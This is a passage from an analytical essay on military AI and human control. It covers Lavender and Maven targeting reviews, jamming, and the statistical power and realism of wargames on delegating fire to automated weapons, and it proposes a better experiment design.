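This is good evidence for the concern about jamming raised in RAND's game with robot vehicles. It also shows that a military can deal with jamming without giving the machine more authority. Both armies have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable does add weight and can snag or break. A game that offers players only manual and automatic settings leaves out this option.

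### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known claim about people approving a machine's targets too quickly comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

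At the reported pace of 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets an hour, or 1,000 in about five and a half hours. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy organisation, argues that someone who must approve 1,000 recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping" them. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had even less time for each aircraft, but they had a simple picture to check and only ten rounds to complete. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group requires far more evidence than identifying an aircraft by the shape of its wings.

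Kahn and colleagues think early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, that level matters more than the length of each review.

Suppose software scores each person, and 1,000 people score above 90, of whom 50 are not militants. If commanders lower the threshold to 70, they might add another 2,000 people, of whom 400 are not militants. The number of non-militants on the list would rise from 50 to 450, even if officers reviewed each name as before.

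In both accounts, Lavender did not fire weapons, and people formally approved the strikes. If the unnamed officers are right, that approval was often close to meaningless. If Kahn and colleagues are right, senior people made the crucial decision when they set the rules for the whole campaign. Neither account involves an officer deciding during a crisis to remove human approval.

The American Maven system raises a similar question about routine. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the targeting performance of a unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Each officer might have better information as a result, or the smaller staff might lack people who would have noticed a mistake. A military that has cut its targeting staff because the software works well would also struggle to return to slower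 human review in the next war.

### Little evidence about who attacks first

These cases provide little evidence about first strikes between major powers. Militaries used the Patriots in Iraq, the drones in Ukraine and Lavender in Gaza after the fighting had begun. The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 is somewhat closer, because the United States could use AI to find targets from the start. Maven's role helps explain the pace of the campaign, but it does not show that AI influenced the decision to go to war. Iran also had no way to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, so the war does not test the fear that two equally armed rivals might have of each other.

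*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces affected American national security experts' decisions in a crisis. The Cato Institute, which hosted a talk by Lin-Greenberg on the research, describes the effect as significant. The first round of the CSIS game produced a null result, but it had no group facing a rival without AI. The experiments make it harder to conclude from that result that experts do not care about a rival's AI.

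An effect on crisis decisions could still make war more or less likely. A government might respond more harshly to a rival that seemed reckless for letting a machine fire. Or it might more readily accept that the shot was a mistake. Neither reaction would be a first strike, since the rival would already have fired.

There is better evidence that people want to match a rival's weapons. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing them. Lushenko's officers did not trust a technology more when they read that China or Russia also had it, but trusting a weapon is different from wanting to build it. Someone who wants the United States to keep up with China may also not want to attack China.

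## How far the findings can be trusted

Most of the randomised games found no significant effect of the AI variable they tested. This is more reassuring if the games could have detected even small effects and if the players behave much like real commanders.

### What 48 teams can detect

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. They also aim for 80 per cent power, which means that the experiment would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. When two groups of teams make a yes-or-no choice, the smallest difference that meets both standards is roughly

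2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of teams in the two groups, and p is the share of all teams that say yes. The 2.8 is 1.96 (from the 5 per cent standard) plus 0.84 (from the 80 per cent standard).

Suppose the 48 Stanford teams split evenly between the more and the less accurate weapon, and about half of them chose automatic fire. The formula gives 2.8 × √(0.25/24 + 0.25/24), or 0.40. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 40 percentage points or more, such as 30 per cent of teams choosing automatic fire with the less accurate weapon and 70 per cent with the more accurate one. For the two CSIS groups, of 14 and 15 players, the formula gives 0.52, or about 50 points.

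A much smaller effect could still matter. If greater accuracy raised the share of commanders who delegate from 40 to 60 per cent, an experiment with 24 teams in each group would miss the change about seven times in ten. If 12 teams in each group chose automatic fire, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) would run from 28 percentage points less delegation to 28 points more. A finding of "no significant effect" means only that this range includes zero.

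| Teams in each group | Smallest difference the experiment would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 24 | 40 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 98 | 20 points |
| 392 | 10 points |

Researchers need four times as many teams to halve the smallest difference they can detect. Some effects in the related surveys are far too small to have been detected in any game so far. For example, West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Researchers would need about 630 teams in each group to detect a gap of that size in how often teams delegate.

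Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 24 teams in each group, a gap must reach 28 percentage points to count as significant. If the true difference is 20 points, any significant result in the right direction therefore overstates it. The heavier strikes in the CSIS game and the restraint of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams both come from even smaller groups, so both effects may be real but weaker than they looked.

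*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023), the largest experiment of this kind, used 425 games of SIGNAL, an online game in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete for territory and resources. In a randomly chosen half of the games, these two players also had "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low yield or mainly disable electronics. The extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2 per cent, which was not significant. Someone used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games, whether or not players had the extra weapons. The margin of error implies that the true figure with the extra weapons could be from about 64 to 81 per cent. That range rules out a very large effect, which the Stanford and CSIS results cannot do, but not an effect of five percentage points.

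### Many tests on few players

CSIS made at least six comparisons and found one significant difference. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). The game in *Human vs. Machine* had 21 possible actions over its two moves, and testing each one separately would raise that chance to 66 per cent. The true figures are probably somewhat lower because a team's choices overlap. Researchers can reduce the risk of false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each test, for instance by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 21. But with 24 teams in each group, the smallest detectable difference would then rise from 40 points to 56.

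A small sample also looks larger when researchers count several choices by one person as if different people had made them. In the first round of the CSIS game, players who did not know about the rival's AI chose severity 3 in about 23 of their 38 choices, compared with 14 of 39 in the other group. If the choices were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time. But each player made three choices, and a cautious player will probably make three cautious ones. If the correlation between one player's choices is 0.5, the 38 choices carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and chance would produce the gap about 13 per cent of the time.

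The same thing can happen in a large dataset. When Reddie and Goldblum analyse nuclear use by player instead of by game, the number of observations doubles to 850 and the standard error shrinks by 29 per cent, but the estimated effect is identical to three decimal places. Entering each game's result twice would produce exactly this pattern, so the extra precision is probably not real. This does not change their conclusion, because the effect is insignificant either way.

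### How players differ from commanders

Wargame players know that their decisions will not kill anyone. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that even in a well-designed game, it is "a leap" to assume that players would think and behave like policymakers who face the destruction of cities. Fear could make real leaders more cautious than players, or it could make them fire at a radar contact that a player would wait to identify.

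Wargames also give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality, according to League and Dawson, and the 73 per cent rate of nuclear use in SIGNAL is hard to explain without it. No real government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, suggests that governments in scenarios do so because the scenarios leave out the political difficulty of that decision. The bias is stronger in some games than in others. In the cyber game by Schneider and colleagues, only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. Those teams had to agree on a plan for a cabinet, while each SIGNAL player sat alone at a browser, trying to get the highest score.

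SIGNAL's players also knew which round would be the last, when nobody could retaliate. Among games without the tailored weapons, the share with nuclear use falls from 73 to about 61 per cent if the final round is left out. A known end may therefore make a late first strike look more attractive than it would in a real crisis, where both governments have to live with the consequences.

The options offered in a survey can influence what people recommend. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about similar crises and let them recommend as many responses as they liked. About 33 per cent of those with only ordinary nuclear weapons recommended using one, compared with 64 per cent of those who also had the tailored weapons. But the second group had more nuclear options to choose from, which may explain part of the difference. When the researchers counted only each person's top recommendation,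 the figures were about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant.

This matters for delegation because the Stanford teams saw automatic fire on a list next to manual control. The list could have made automatic fire look like a normal order, or made keeping a person in charge seem like the respectable choice. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, cites an older review which found that people in experiments care more about making a good impression than about helping the experimenter. Officials sitting among colleagues may reject automatic fire partly to make a good impression. The cyber game provides more convincing evidence because its vulnerable teams came up with automatic nuclear launch themselves.

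Most players in these games were also American, and they mostly played advisers or planners. In SIGNAL, players with more education or a background in national security did not differ much from others in whether they used nuclear weapons at all. That is mildly reassuring about using experts to stand in for presidents, but it is little evidence of how a captain with 90 seconds to act would behave.

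Because the researchers assigned players to the two groups at random, a bias that affects both groups equally should not create a false difference between them, but it can hide a real one. For example, if almost no official will choose automatic fire in front of colleagues, the weapon's accuracy cannot change their answers much, even if accuracy would change what they do at sea.

### Results that come from the rules

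A wargame's finding can depend on a number the organisers chose before play began. Suppose ten missiles are approaching a ship, and the organisers assume that a crew can stop four if a person approves each shot, while automatic fire can stop all ten. Players who keep human approval will lose the ship, and the organisers will probably conclude that speed forces commanders to delegate. If they had assumed that the crew could stop nine, the same players might have kept control and done fairly well.

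The Army's cyber exercise and the Stanford game both built in an advantage for speed. The assumption that speed gives an advantage may be reasonable, but players' reactions to it are not evidence that it is true. The scripted accident in the Stanford and Hoover games could also make every team that faces it warier of automation in the second move.

Organisers can also influence a result during play. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) warn in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that, in the worst case, the "white cell", the staff who decide the outcome of each move, could steer a game towards a result that justifies a sponsor's programme. Tecott describes adjudicators who make rough guesses because they are short of time, or who steer a game to teach students something. A teacher who wants officers to worry about nuclear escalation has a good reason to let a conventional war escalate, but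 a researcher who later counts that game as evidence will overestimate the danger.

Even careful professionals get wargame rules wrong. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) reviewed declassified games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. Curry still considers the games invaluable, but not as forecasts. Games about AI weapons are probably more prone to such errors, because their designers must guess how software will perform in a type of war nobody has fought.

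### Why researchers use games anyway

The strongest argument for wargames is that the alternatives are worse. In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend games for studying events that are rare or hard to observe, and a war between great powers with AI-enabled weapons has never happened. According to Tecott's summary, they think games come closer to real behaviour than surveys do, because players become absorbed in the crisis, often have relevant experience, argue with each other and face the consequences of their decisions.

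Games also record reasoning that a survey would miss. Reddie (2024) notes in a lecture that they capture strategic interaction, or how each side responds to the other's moves. A survey can show that people respond more mildly to the loss of a drone, but it would probably not record officers joking about it. Officials can also learn from a game that proves nothing statistically. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, says that Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, helped shift US policy away from the idea that governments can control nuclear escalation.

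These advantages depend on how a game is designed. Scripting the opponents removed most of the interaction from some of the games, and in the cyber game the organisers did not work out what each team's plan would achieve. The general defence of wargames therefore applies only partly to these games.

Supporters also disagree about whether games should be used for prediction. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise using them to explain decisions, not to predict them. Tecott finds this too modest, because anyone who understands what causes a behaviour should be better at predicting it. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, similarly argues that predictive value is critical because most wargames concern the future, although many veteran gamers object. Tecott's argument is the stronger one here, because a navy that reads that accuracy had no effect on delegation will want to predict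 whether its own officers would behave the same way.

*Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in *Science*, proposed using large, repeatable games to get such evidence. Goldblum and Reddie suggest using one to test whether software that advises on nuclear decisions makes escalation more likely.

### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Researchers can check role-play against conflicts that have already ended. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, did this with six real disputes, mostly about business or pay. Twenty-one game theorists and 290 other people, mostly students, read descriptions of the disputes and picked the most likely decision from a list. Another 933 people, also mostly students, acted out the disputes in groups, and Green treated each group's decision as its forecast. On average, 64 per cent of the role-play forecasts were right, compared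 with 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for the other people who read the descriptions.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one dispute, in which only one party was present, and added three. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Random guess | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
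|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telecoms company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about an expensive investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
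| Iraq and Syria near war over water, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. The most common role-play decision was right in seven of them, and the game theorists' most common answer was right in three, so repeating a game seems to help. Role-play can also reveal a risk that people underestimate. Armstrong describes a negotiation over a journal's royalties that ended with the contract being cancelled. People using their own judgement put the chance of cancellation at 12 per cent, compared with 42 per cent from role-play.

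Only the dispute between Iraq and Syria resembles the crises in the AI games. Syria had dammed the Euphrates, both countries were massing troops, and Saudi Arabia had called them together to talk. Nine of ten groups of student role-players had Syria release more water instead of going to war, which is what happened. This is some evidence that players don't fight merely because a game lets them, although a scenario that ends with a mediator encourages players to settle. Six of eight game theorists also predicted the outcome correctly, and with so few forecasts, the difference in accuracy between them and the role-players could easily be luck.

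Erev and colleagues and Goodwin suggested that some conflicts might suit game theory better than those in the original study, so Green added three that seemed to. Game theorists got 39 per cent right on the new conflicts, up from 26 per cent, but role-play got 63 per cent right. Reviewers also objected to the small number of experts and conflicts and to the risk that participants would do what the researchers expected. Armstrong replied that a survey of experts needs only five to 20 people, and that most of the biases in the design favoured the game theorists.

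Green wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, which may have made the right answers easier to find. There is no sign that the theorists built formal models, so the study compares role-play more with theorists' hunches than with game theory. The evidence also comes largely from two collaborators, because Armstrong had supplied the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts. In a reply to critics, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green agreed that it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the research.

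Expertise did not appear to affect the accuracy of forecasts, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, although experts had expected it to. This is encouraging for wargames that cannot recruit presidents as players. Students who acted out the nurses' strike were about as accurate as anyone could hope, though they had never run a hospital or a union.

But Green tested whether role-play predicts how a conflict ends, while the AI experiments test whether changing one fact changes a decision. A game can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a new weapon would raise the chance of a first strike in a real crisis from 2 to 4 per cent. A game whose players are too quick to attack might show 70 and 72 per cent, which is far too high but gives the right difference. Another game might correctly predict peace in both cases but miss that the risk had doubled. Nobody seems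 to have checked a wargame's estimate of a weapon's effect against a real crisis, and there has not yet been a crisis that would allow this check for AI-enabled weapons.

### A better test

A better experiment would vary the speed of the attack. Organisers could tell half the teams that missiles will arrive 90 seconds after the radar detects them, and tell the other half ten minutes. Teams would write their rules of engagement in advance and then face an attack in real time. This would show what officials authorise beforehand and whether they change the setting when missiles appear on the screen.

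A wargame can test the claim about first strikes only if some players can gain from striking first. SIGNAL's designers randomised the order of turns so that nobody had a consistent first-mover advantage. This suited their question but would remove the danger that analysts of AI weapons describe. In a new game, a surprise attack might destroy 80 per cent of the rival's missiles in half of the games and 20 per cent in the rest. At each level, researchers would tell players in half of the games that this ability came from AI, and players in the other half that it came from ordinary sensors and missiles with identical performance. They could then tell whether players react to AI itself or would react to any equally effective weapon.

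People would play both governments, so that one side's precautions could frighten the other. Software would decide the results using published rules, and the weapons would make mistakes at random, at the rate the players had been told. A team that keeps a human in the loop would then have fewer accidents on average, and inadvertent escalation could happen unscripted. The game would end at a random time, and the players would do well if the crisis ended peacefully.

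The organisers should measure delegation directly. Each team would first write its orders in its own words, so that a menu of options doesn't influence its answer. It would then state whether each type of system (missiles, uncrewed boats, crewed ships and crewed aircraft) must wait for approval, may fire while a person watches, or may fire unsupervised. Teams would also name the person who approves each shot. Before every attack, they would record how likely they thought the other side was to attack and what they hoped to achieve.

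Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If teams set their rules before the two sides interact, each team counts as a separate observation, so 98 games would provide 196 teams, or 98 for each attack speed. That is enough to detect a 20-point difference in delegation. A first strike depends on both sides, so each game counts only once, and the same 98 games could detect a difference of about 28 points. With four people on each team, the experiment would need 784 players. Schneider and colleagues recruited 580 for the cyber game, and SIGNAL filled 1,275 places online. League and Dawson are right that no human game could vary everything that might matter, so the researchers would have to leave out some factors, such as crew training.

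They should also preregister the study by publishing the main outcomes, the number of teams and the planned analysis before anyone plays. With two main outcomes, they could test each at the 2.5 per cent level, which would raise the smallest detectable difference in delegation only from 20 to 22 points. They could also state in advance the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. If they chose ten points, they would need at least 193 teams in each group to show that the true effect was smaller, even if the measured difference was zero.

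Other researchers should then run the same game in another country and with a different crisis. Naval officers would be especially useful as players, because some have had to decide when to switch a ship's guns to automatic.
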